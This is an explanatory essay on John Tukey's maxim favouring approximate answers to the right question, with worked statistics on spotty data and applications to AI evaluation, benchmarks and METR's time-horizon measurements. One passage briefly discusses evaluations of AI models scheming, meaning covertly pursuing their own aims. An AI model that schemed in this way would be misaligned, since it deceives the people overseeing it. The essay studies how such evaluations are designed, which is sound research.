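# Tukey's maxim on approximate answers to the right question, and its use in AI safety research

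## What Tukey argued in 1962

AI evaluation systematically assesses what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it may have. Interpretability research uses a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that it could serve as a form of evaluation. In both fields, researchers can work carefully on a question that nobody needed answered. For example, an evaluation may give a model's exact score on a fixed set of laboratory tasks, when a company deciding whether to release the model wants to know what it will do outside the laboratory. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats the gap between laboratory results and behaviour outside the laboratory as a persistent problem. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*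 (2025), interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even of neural networks that have learned nothing because their internal settings are still random.

John Tukey's 67-page paper *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) set out what he thought had gone wrong in statistics and how the field might recover. Tukey, who worked at Princeton University and Bell Telephone Laboratories, had begun to doubt that "statistician" was the right word for him, since he took it to mean someone interested in inference from the particular to the general. His own interest was in data analysis, which he took to include planning how to gather data, procedures for analysing them, techniques for interpreting the results, and whatever parts of mathematical statistics apply. Formal inference from a sample to a population is one part of it.

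In section 11, "Facing uncertainty", Tukey states what he calls the most important maxim for data analysis to heed, and one that many statisticians seem to have shunned: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague ..." He puts the sentence in quotation marks but names no source, although he attributes other sayings in the paper to particular colleagues. It is therefore unclear whether he was quoting somebody or setting off his own words. Hand (2023) calls it the paper's "famous remark", and later authors have both relied on it and disputed it.

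Tukey's argument depends largely on two qualifications, that the right question is "often vague" and that the wrong question "can always be made precise." Questions that matter to people tend to be vague, such as whether a school is teaching well. A related question, such as what the average mark was on one morning's test, has an exact answer. Since anyone can make a wrong question precise, a precise answer is no evidence that the question was the right one.

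In the next sentence, Tukey explains that data analysis has to progress by approximate answers because "its knowledge of what the problem really is will at best be approximate". This uncertainty is in how the problem is stated, so exact calculation cannot remove it. He argues that analysts who deny this give up a large body of approximate knowledge and become less alert to the particular ways in which their knowledge is incomplete in each case.

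Near the end of the paper, Tukey argues that results presented as precisely derived will still be approximate in application, because formal assumptions are never broad enough to cover real situations. Some admittedly approximate results will turn out closer to fact. He adds that an approximate answer can nearly always replace an exact one, "provided the quality of the approximation is matched to the problem", meaning that the answer is good enough for its intended use.

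### The case against optimising too early

The maxim closes a longer argument about how statisticians spend their effort. Tukey thought that work on any specific problem of data analysis grows through one natural chain:

1. Someone recognises a problem.
2. People use one technique on it.
3. People use competing techniques.
4. They compare the techniques roughly.
5. They compare them by a precise criterion.
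6. They optimise by a precise criterion, looking for the technique that scores best on it.
7. They compare techniques by several criteria.

Tukey paired the first two steps and the last two, and said that the order within a pair carried no meaning. In a parenthesis about the fifth step, he describes the criterion as precise "and thereby inadequate". This is a strong claim, because it means that precision itself makes the criterion inadequate. To state a criterion exactly, a statistician must fix things that the real problem leaves open, such as the shape of the data's distribution or which kind of mistake is worst. Tukey asserts this more than he argues for it, and the paper's best support for it is the example of spotty data below.

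He used the chain to set out two commandments for new problems. The first is to praise and use work that has got only as far as rough comparison, or competing techniques, or even a single technique. The second is to urge such work on to the next stage, with special emphasis on the earlier stages. Some statisticians, he wrote, seemed instead to equate statistics with optimisation, an attitude that, if it spread, would guarantee "a dried-up, encysted field".

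Tukey draws here on George Kimball's 1958 critique of operations research. Kimball observed that when someone finds the "best" solution to a problem, someone else often finds a better one by pointing out a variable nobody had suspected. He concluded that once a moderately good solution exists, it is seldom worth spending much time to turn it into the best one. Tukey restates this as a preference for "meliorizing" (making better) a complex problem over optimising an easy one. Kimball's observation rests on experience and is not a general proof, but it identifies how an optimum fails. Even if the mathematics is flawless, the result can be worse than a cruder answer because the optimisation left out a variable.

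Tukey was also troubled that many statisticians found it essential to begin with a probability model containing an unknown quantity, and then look for a good estimate of that quantity. He wanted them sometimes to begin instead with a summary of the data that people already found useful, and ask what it could reasonably be said to estimate. The question then comes partly from the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an analyst must state it exactly at the outset.

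Tukey still thought mathematicians were right to optimise, because it draws attention to a small subset of the possibilities, often leads to general principles and sharpens concepts. He wrote that "danger only comes from mathematical optimizing when the results are taken too seriously." Students of elementary calculus, he noted, learn which shapes enclose the most volume for the least surface, yet nobody complains that milk bottles are neither spherical nor cylindrical. Everybody understands that the exercise leaves out most of what matters about a bottle, such as whether it stands up. Tukey thought the optimum results of mathematical statistics could be most valuable to people who likewise treated them as guidance rather than as the answer.

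### The objections of Box and Kiefer

Tukey quotes his opponents at some length. George Box had complained in 1956 about a paper that gave the approximate distributions of various test criteria without justifying the tests. Without some principle for choosing among possible criteria, Box wrote, statisticians could look forward only to "an infinity of test criteria and an infinity of papers" describing them. Praising work for reaching the stage of competing techniques does seem to invite this.

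Tukey replied, half-jokingly, that an endless supply of methods for one question would begin to trouble him only once he had at least four that nobody had been able to tell apart. He also quoted G. A. Barnard, who thought in 1959 that time series analysts had the reverse problem and, out of habit, calculated too few kinds of statistic. This is a fair answer for fields where methods are scarce, but a weaker one where they are plentiful. Another quotation in the paper is more relevant to those fields: F. Yates warned in 1955 that a person could get any answer he wanted by going round to enough statisticians. Tukey thought that this warning, if taken too seriously, amounted to a wish for statistics to become an authority that issues "official" results, and he considered even that danger smaller than the danger of too much optimisation. His reply doesn't resolve Yates's worry, because an analyst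 who is free to choose among methods can pick the one that gives a welcome result.

J. Kiefer, a theorist of optimum experimental designs, raised a deeper objection in 1959. If a scientist brought him a complex problem for which he could not compute a good procedure, he would offer the best that his intuition and reason could produce rather than make the scientist wait for theory. But he would not be satisfied with it, because the aim of the subject was "the determination of procedures which are proved to be good". Kiefer thought the rational approach was to state the problem and the criterion first and then find the design. He sensibly guarded against self-deception by ruling out any later change to the statement to justify a design that prejudiced intuition favoured.

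C. L. Mallows answered that starting from an attractive design and looking for criteria it satisfies was no more reprehensible than starting from an attractive criterion and looking for designs, since either route can produce surprises. Barnard proposed a repeated cycle of seeing what the designs already in use achieve and improving them, adjusting the criteria along the way. Tukey asked where Kiefer's certainty comes from. An optimum depends on assumptions and criteria that somebody has to choose using judgment, so a proof of optimality still relies on judgment, but only at the first step. Kiefer's rule prevents later changes to the initial statement of the problem, which is useful if the statement is right but also preserves its errors if it is only approximately right, as the maxim assumes.

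### Spotty data: an example with numbers

Tukey called data "spotty" when some values stray much further than the rest would suggest. Surveyors had long distinguished errors, which they must live with, from blunders, whose effects they must avoid. Paul Olmstead, who had wide experience with engineering data, maintained that about 10% of it is typically "wild shots".

An analyst can estimate the centre of such a set of measurements with the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the measurements divided by their number, and the median is the middle value when they are sorted. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. An estimate also has a variance, which describes how much it would vary from sample to sample, and a smaller variance makes a better estimate. This variation is sampling error, the random error of a measurement,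 which shrinks as data are added.

Tukey modelled spotty data as a mixture. Most observations follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation 1, and a share ε of them follows a wider normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation k. The calculation that follows is not his. It applies two textbook formulas to his mixture, for n independent observations, the second of them an approximation for large samples:

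Variance of the mean = [(1 − ε) + εk²] / n

Variance of the median ≈ 1 / [4n f(0)²], where f(0) = [(1 − ε) + ε/k] / √(2π)

In the second formula, f(0) is the height of the mixture's curve at its centre, which measures how densely the observations cluster there. Substituting it gives about 1.57 / (n[(1 − ε) + ε/k]²). With 10% wild shots, ε is 0.1. The mean's figure is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.80 for k = 3 and 0.9 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.40 for k = 5. The median's figure is 1.57 / 0.933² for k = 3 and 1.57 / 0.92² for k = 5.

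| Data | Variance of the mean | Variance of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly normal, standard deviation 1 | 1/n | about 1.57/n |
| 10% of observations with standard deviation 3 | 1.80/n | about 1.80/n |
| 10% of observations with standard deviation 5 | 3.40/n | about 1.86/n |

For exactly normal data the mean is the best estimate, and an analyst who used the median would need 57% more observations to match it. When the wild shots have three times the usual standard deviation, the mean loses this advantage. At five times, an analyst using the mean needs about 83% more observations than one using the median. This is because wild shots add to the mean's variance through k², which grows without limit, but affect the median only by lowering the density of observations at the centre, so the median's variance never exceeds 1.94/n. The theorem that the mean is optimal is still true, but it concerns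 exactly normal data, and an analyst with spotty data needs to know which estimate is best for spotty data.

*Robust Estimation*, a survey of this line of work, puts the efficiency of the mean at only about 70% in the middle case and ranks it below the median, whereas the formulas above show a tie. The difference would hardly have mattered to Tukey, who advised in 1960 that there is little sense in reading an efficiency figure more finely than to within 10% of itself (quoted in Kafadar 2003, *John Tukey and Robustness*).

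Analysts often can't tell which case applies by looking at the data, since, as Cook points out, a mixture of this kind may look normal. Very little contamination is also enough to change which method is best. Kafadar recounts that Tukey's 1960 study compared two measures of spread on data with wild shots at three times the usual standard deviation. The standard deviation is better for exactly normal data, where the mean absolute deviation, which averages plain distances instead of squared ones, is only 88% as efficient. Tukey reported that the ranking reverses once wild shots make up 1.8% of the data. The correct figure, due to Peter Huber, is 0.18%, or about two observations in a thousand, which strengthens Tukey's conclusion.

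Tukey deliberately began with symmetrical distributions because they leave the least doubt about what to take as the "true value". The mixture in this example is symmetrical, so the mean and the median estimate the same centre and differ only in sampling error. In lopsided data, such as incomes, they are different quantities. An analyst who reports one when the reader needs the other introduces bias, a systematic gap between what a study measures and what one wants to know, which more data will not close.

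For moderately spotty data, Tukey favoured compromises such as the trimmed mean over the median. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With 11 normal observations, dropping two from each end raises the variance of the average by about 12%, from 0.091 to 0.102. With 11 observations from a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely long tails, the plain mean has infinite variance, while the trimmed mean's variance is finite.

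Tukey was ready to recommend a significance test based on the trimmed mean once he had a few facts about its behaviour, some of them from simulation. He conceded that nobody could then guarantee its error rates on real data or call it optimal in any specific sense. He added, in capital letters, that nobody had ever been able to say these things of Student's t, the standard test for a mean, either. Statisticians had started using Student's t immediately, based on some sampling experiments and rough curves, because, in his words, "it filled an aching void".

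Student's t is a good precedent, but it does not show that informal judgment will usually pick procedures as good. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought the opening and closing sections of the 1962 paper should be required reading for any aspiring statistician. But he said the approach works only for people with a good share of Tukey's intuition and judgment, and that Tukey himself recommended some procedures too early and defined many without a clearly stated goal. One of them, median polish, splits a table of numbers into row effects, column effects and leftovers by taking medians repeatedly. Each pass reduces the total size of the leftovers, and the procedure usually stops within a few percent of the smallest possible total. In an example due to F. J. Anscombe, however, it can stop arbitrarily far above that minimum, which is the kind of fault Kiefer's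 insistence on proof was meant to catch.

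## How later researchers have used and disputed the maxim

Peng (2019), in *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, retells a story about median polish, the procedure Huber faulted. In the story, Tukey asked a student what the procedure was good for, and the student answered that it summarised the rows and columns of a table. Tukey replied that its benefit was to create more data, namely the leftovers from the fit, which help an analyst see whether anything is unusual and whether the question is well put. Peng calls the story a legend. If it is true, Tukey cared less than Huber did about how close the procedure comes to the smallest possible total, although leftovers from a badly stopped fit could also mislead an analyst.

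Peng takes the maxim to mean that analysts should work on the question before they try to strengthen the answer. He draws a diagram with the quality of the question on the horizontal axis and the strength of the evidence on the vertical axis. In his experience, people almost always start with a poor question and weak evidence, though he thinks most of them assume that their question is excellent and that they only have to pick the optimal procedure. They improve the question by looking at the data, considering context and subject knowledge, and trying several procedures, some of them far from optimal.

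Peng differs from Tukey on vague questions. Tukey accepted that the right question is often vague, but Peng warns that a vague question can at best produce a vague answer "that may not lead to any useful decisions". He thinks analysts can start with a vague question but should sharpen it as they go. This is a sensible amendment, but in his diagram Peng treats sharpness and quality as the same thing, and a sharper question can be a worse one. For example, asking for the average mark on one morning's test is sharper than asking whether a school is teaching well, but it is a worse question. Peng offers no way to tell whether a sharper question is also a better one.

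In his 2023 rereading, Hand was more interested in Tukey's case for using a variety of approaches. Tukey compared statisticians with British admirals in the days of sail, who all manoeuvred on the same principles because they could not communicate. Statisticians can communicate, so they have more to gain from attacking a problem in different ways. Hand also suspects that Tukey's question of how much to know about a new method before using it matters less and less, because people now tend to adopt new tools immediately and hope the gain outweighs the risk. If Hand is right, Tukey's advice to use half-developed methods is less needed now than in 1962, when Tukey thought the field was too cautious.

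### Precision beyond what the purpose needs

Kern (2013), in *Inferential statistics, power estimates, and study design formalities*, applies the maxim to biomedicine. He complains that the p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, encourages researchers to pin down exact figures. His example is a diagnostic marker that fails in nearly half of patients. He argues that observing this quickly is far more useful than establishing much later that the failure rate is 47%, or that the marker definitely fails less often than another.

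A standard sample-size calculation, which is not Kern's, gives an idea of how many patients a researcher would need. With 100 patients, the researcher can estimate the failure rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to reject the marker. Distinguishing a marker that fails in 47% of patients from one that fails in 49% would take about 9,800 patients in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

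Both studies ask how often a marker fails, so Kern's example illustrates needless precision rather than a wrong question. The example depends on Tukey's condition that the approximation be good enough for its intended use. A difference of two percentage points would matter a great deal if the figures were death rates under two treatments, and Kern accepts formal inference for comparing treatments when small improvements matter. He also likens the maxim to Aristotle's view that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. The resemblance is partial, because Aristotle's limit comes from the subject itself, while Tukey's comes from how little the analyst knows about the problem.

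Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, heads a section on approximation with a paraphrase of the maxim that leaves out both of Tukey's qualifications. He says a good enough answer will often do, such as one that is within 5% of the truth or has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If errors are truly random and runs are independent, a second run reduces a 1% chance of error to 0.01%. He also recommends rough analysis. Suppose a program performs ten billion memory operations, finds 95% of them in a fast cache and waits 100 nanoseconds for each of the others. If memory access is the bottleneck, the program will take about 50 seconds, and the designer can usually stop the analysis there.

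In these examples the question is already exact and only the answer is rough. Lampson gets closer to Tukey's meaning when he describes agile software development, in which programmers quickly build something from an approximate specification and let users' reactions guide the next version. He also observes that people who translate a prose specification into mathematics usually discover they had overlooked many details, which is a good reason to attempt precision. So trying to state a question exactly can show what is vague about it, even if the exact version is the wrong one to answer.

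Some similar sayings leave out the question and compare a rough answer with a mistaken one. A comment on FlowingData, a blog about data visualisation, cites a line credited to Tukey that begins "Be approximately right", and Lampson's list of quotations includes Leonard Lodish's 1974 article on a "vaguely right" way to allocate a sales force. Tukey's advice is harder to follow because the exact answer he warned against may be a correct answer to the wrong question.

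### Target substitution and the maxim in AI research

*EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020) gives an example of a correct answer that misleads. A researcher who has to store blood from 100 animals asks a colleague how much buffer solution the colleague bought for the same job. The colleague truthfully answers two bottles, so the researcher buys two but needs only one. She wanted to know how much the colleague had used, but asked how much the colleague had bought. According to the paper, the danger is that people interpret an answer as if it belonged to the question they meant to ask.

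Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, use the term target substitution for replacing a difficult scientific question with one that is easier to compute. In their example, a user asks an AI system whether a treatment reduces mortality. The system may fit a model that predicts who will die, then report the model's coefficient for the treatment or a ranking of the most useful predictors. Neither is in general the causal effect, which is the difference the treatment makes. For instance, if doctors give the treatment mainly to the sickest patients, it can appear harmful even though it saves lives.

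They also consider a system that recommends a treatment for the people at highest predicted risk. With invented figures, suppose treatment lowers Ann's risk of death from 40% to 39% and Ben's from 10% to 4%. Ranking by risk puts Ann first, although Ben gains six times as much.

Sosa and Betancourt argue from such examples and do not measure how often AI systems make the substitution. They plausibly explain that a system can produce a polished answer before anyone has formulated the question precisely, and that the answer's fluency hides the substitution. They propose that statisticians translate the problem into a mathematically well-defined target. Tukey might have found this too demanding at the start of an investigation, but it is a useful reminder that a precise question can also be the right one. They cite his 1962 paper for a different point, that statistical methods develop in response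 to changes in how people generate and analyse data.

No research paper on AI evaluation, interpretability or the choice of problems in AI alignment has turned up that quotes the maxim, so the following sections apply it to AI work that does not cite it. You On AI Field Guide's *John Tukey*, an unsigned online entry, does quote the maxim. It equates the wrong question with the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models, but offers no study in support. Benchmark scores are not always exact answers either, since *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that their developers rarely performed statistical tests. *Position* (2024), a machine-learning paper on causal models, draws on a different idea of Tukey's, his 1960 distinction between conclusions, which people should rarely have to revise, and decisions, which they make in order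 to act for now.

Some people who work on AI evaluation make similar arguments in their own words. Hughes, in *evals are measurements not tests*, explains how far to trust an evaluation's score, but warns that statistics cannot fix an evaluation that "measures the wrong thing precisely". In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researcher Orallo objects to studies in which researchers try a prompt, see a model scheme (covertly pursue aims of its own) and report a discovery. Orallo thinks the right questions for safety are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. These are much harder to answer than whether the behaviour ever occurred.

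### Did Tukey lead researchers away from models?

Shepp (2007), in *Statistical thinking*, suggested that data miners and neural-network researchers neglected mathematical modelling, "misled perhaps by misinterpretation" of Tukey's views. He did not quote the maxim. He was criticizing exploratory data analysis, Tukey's term for examining data to see what they contain before testing a hypothesis. Shepp wanted solutions to depend on the physics or biology of the problem, and thought that methods confined to the data cut statistics off from other sciences.

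Shepp's best example comes from Bell Laboratories, where several groups were trying to make computers read handwritten digits for sorting post. Neural networks and standard statistical methods misread 2 or 3% of the digits. An engineer, whom Shepp calls Patrice Simaud, used the fact that a digit remains the same digit when someone writes it with a thicker pen, tilts it or shifts it. He made seven altered versions of each new image and searched for the training example closest to the family of images they defined. By Shepp's account, the method failed only on digits that people could not read either. It was slow, and neural networks eventually matched its accuracy and ran faster. Shepp guessed that their designers had learned from Simaud's results.

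The example is good evidence for modelling, but it also fits the maxim. Simaud asked which changes leave a digit the same, while the statistical approach Shepp describes minimised a precisely defined distance between images. Shepp also worried that a network trained to tell dogs from cats might pick up something that all the dogs in its training pictures happened to share, which would give a good answer to the wrong question.

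Shepp's account of Tukey is less convincing. In his abstract, Shepp blames a misinterpretation, but he later says Tukey himself advised looking at data without trying to model them. Kern quotes Tukey as writing that exploratory analysis "can never be the whole story". According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), Tukey did not want scientists to take promising exploratory results seriously until later studies had confirmed them.

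Tukey also relied on models, but he objected to letting one model, assumed to be true, prescribe the procedure. *An Approximation Based Theory of Linear Regression* (2024) reproduces a 1993 passage in which he advised statisticians to choose a procedure by learning how the alternatives behave under various models, which he called challenges. The mixture with 10% wild shots is one such challenge. Statisticians can learn from it that the mean is fragile without believing that real data follow it exactly.

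Shepp gives no evidence that neural-network researchers were following Tukey, and one of his predictions has failed. He thought a Russian-to-English machine translator would have to work from key words and rules and somehow understand the meaning of a passage, and that neural networks were the wrong approach. Neural networks now translate well without hand-written rules. This weakens his general case for modelling, but not his concern about what a network has learned from its training data.

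### When a precise answer to a nearby question is better

A reader of FlowingData wanted to add "relative to what question or situation" to the maxim. The complaint is fair, because Tukey gave no rule for deciding how close a nearby question must be for a precise answer to it to be better than a rough answer to the right one. A short calculation, which is not Tukey's, can illustrate such a rule.

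Suppose that a study's error has two parts: a fixed bias b, and a random part e that averages zero and has standard deviation s, the sampling error. The squared error is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². On average the middle term vanishes and e² becomes s², which leaves:

Mean squared error = bias² + sampling error²

The square root of this is the study's typical error. Suppose officials want to measure, on a 100-point scale, how much a district's pupils have learned in a year. They could give many pupils a test their schools have coached them for, interview a few pupils at length, or give many pupils an unfamiliar test that covers most of the syllabus. The biases and sampling errors below are invented, and the last two columns use the rule that sampling error falls with the square root of the amount of data.

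| Study | Bias | Sampling error | Typical error | With 4 times the data | With 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached test | 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Interviews | 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar test | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The interviews are more accurate than the coached test despite having five times its sampling error, as one would expect from the maxim. But they are less accurate than the unfamiliar test, which answers a slightly different question precisely. With the original amount of data, any test with a sampling error of 1 is more accurate than these interviews if its bias is below about 5.3 points. The unfamiliar test loses its advantage once the officials have about five times as much data for each method, because the interviews' remaining error is then mostly bias, and they are less biased than the test.

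The formula assumes that "how much pupils have learned" has a single true value, which a vague question may not have. It also treats one error of 10 points as being as bad as a hundred errors of 1 point, which may not match what the officials care about. Peng interprets Tukey's 1962 paper to mean that an analyst may minimise mean squared error but should not treat this as the goal of data analysis.

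A more practical difficulty is that officials would not know the biases. Suppose the coached test gives an average of 70. Pupils may have learned 70 points' worth with no bias, or 60 points' worth with a bias of 10, and the test results would look the same. Sosa and Betancourt prove more generally that if two states of the world produce identical distributions of data but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimation method can converge to the correct value in both, however much data it uses. Its estimates would have to converge to two different numbers from the same distribution of data.

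They give missing survey answers as an example. Suppose 60% of people respond and half of those answer yes. Then 30% of the whole population answered yes, and the 40% who didn't respond could all have said yes or all have said no, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A larger survey with the same response rate would estimate the response rate and the share of yes answers more precisely, but the range would stay just as wide.

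Sosa and Betancourt list what can help, including stronger assumptions, a new study design and evidence from outside the data. The interviews in the school example are evidence of this last kind. If both biases are upward, the coached test result will on average be 8 points above the interview result. With the original sampling errors, that gap is only about 1.6 times its standard deviation, so officials could easily attribute it to chance. With ten times as many interviews, it would be about 4.3 times, which is hard to dismiss. Officials therefore need at least a rough answer to the right question before they can tell whether a precise answer to a nearby one will do. Even then, comparing the two results would not reveal the interviews' own bias of 2 points.

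## Measuring what AI systems can do

People who evaluate AI models face much the same choice as the officials in the school example. They can take a precise score from a test that may measure the wrong thing, or a rougher answer to the question they care about. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability or property it is said to measure, and low construct validity is a source of bias.

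*Measuring what Matters* examined how well developers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. Andrew Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models, then used a language model to cut these to 522. 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, and their agreement with the first reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

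About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. For example, people define "harmlessness" in many ways. So about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer, and 41% used it alone. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

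Exact matching makes a score look more precise than it is, because the questions are only a sample of those the developers could have asked. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%, and another model that scores 73% may be no better. Many benchmarks therefore don't give even the exact answer to the wrong question that Tukey warned against. By the review's figures, 59% lacked an agreed definition and 84% lacked any statistical treatment, so at least 43% had both faults. A benchmark without an agreed definition may still measure something useful, but that is hard to check.

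Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are more doubtful of it as a measure of logical reasoning.

### How METR computes a time horizon

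METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, asks a vaguer question: how much work can an AI do unaided? Its answer is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
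2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.
3. It runs each AI model about six times on every task.
4. For each model, it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

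The curve has the equation log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are 1 at 60 minutes and 4 at 12 minutes, so making a task five times shorter multiplies the odds by four. The odds for a task of t minutes are then (60/t)^k, where 5^k = 4 and k is about 0.86. For a four-hour task, the odds are (60/240)^0.86, or about 0.30. The model would therefore finish about 0.30/1.30, or 23%, of four-hour tasks, even though it would fail 20% of 12-minute tasks.

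A model can therefore fail some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed on another third.

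When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. That trend would have taken them to about seven hours by November 2026, but they grew faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

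### Objections and METR's replies

Critics pointed out early that METR had few long tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, agreed in January 2026 that this was becoming a problem. METR (2026) then enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May the larger collection was also inadequate for the best models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks introduced in November are a further fix, but each fix takes more work than the last. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

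The error bars are also wide. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. His defence is that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon. That trend is unaffected if every horizon h is wrong by the same factor c. Because log₂(ch) = log₂ c + log₂ h, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same.

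ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. In a note on its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) identified an error in the other direction. Noise in the task lengths may make the best models' horizons about 30% too high, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

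The trend is more vulnerable to errors that grow with task length. The original paper estimated the times for most of its longer tasks instead of measuring them, and Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Another objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR accepts this and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

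Evidence from workplaces suggests that the gap is large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times Google's.

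Naam's ratios are probably less reliable than they look. The horizons in the comparison are extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also fragile in real work. If a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible as set, perhaps because a file is missing, even a perfect worker could not do better than 80%, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. Still, a model can evidently do much less inside a company than a casual reader would infer from its horizon.

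The most serious objection to the trend concerns training. Developers can use any task that a program can score for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Kwa concedes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, "which is hard". METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which prevents developers from training on those tasks but not on similar ones. If developers train more on such tasks each year, the bias will grow, and some of the measured growth will come from practice at work that programs can score.

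METR's November update partly answers this objection because it includes work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are cruder than the time horizon, but they come closer to the parts of research that automatic scoring leaves out.

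The last objection concerns the vertical axis of METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step is the same amount of "better", as each degree is the same amount of "hotter". He argues that no such scale exists. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear case of unequal steps. They re-estimated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting difficulty rise with task length along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

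Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduced METR's chart. This supports METR's ranking of models, but it also supports Lewis's argument. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an equal rise in the ability score, so progress that is exponential in minutes is steady on the ability scale. METR shows that an exponential curve fits the horizons better than a straight line does, but this answers a narrower question. METR has a better defence in Kwa's point that human time makes a benchmark result intuitive, since an ability score of 2.3 would mean nothing to most people.

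### When people read a rough figure as an exact one

For some uses, the time horizon meets Tukey's condition that an approximation be good enough for the problem. An error of a factor of two hardly matters when asking whether models have progressed from tasks of minutes to tasks of many hours, but it matters a great deal when comparing two new models. Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR doesn't help readers with this when it reports horizons to the minute.

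A fixed threshold would be even riskier. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, a measurement of 27 hours would not reliably show that a model was over the threshold. With an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

People can also read more from the curve than the data support. In the worked example, the same equation gives a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds. The calculation is correct, but METR's data contain almost no evidence for or against that figure. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty.

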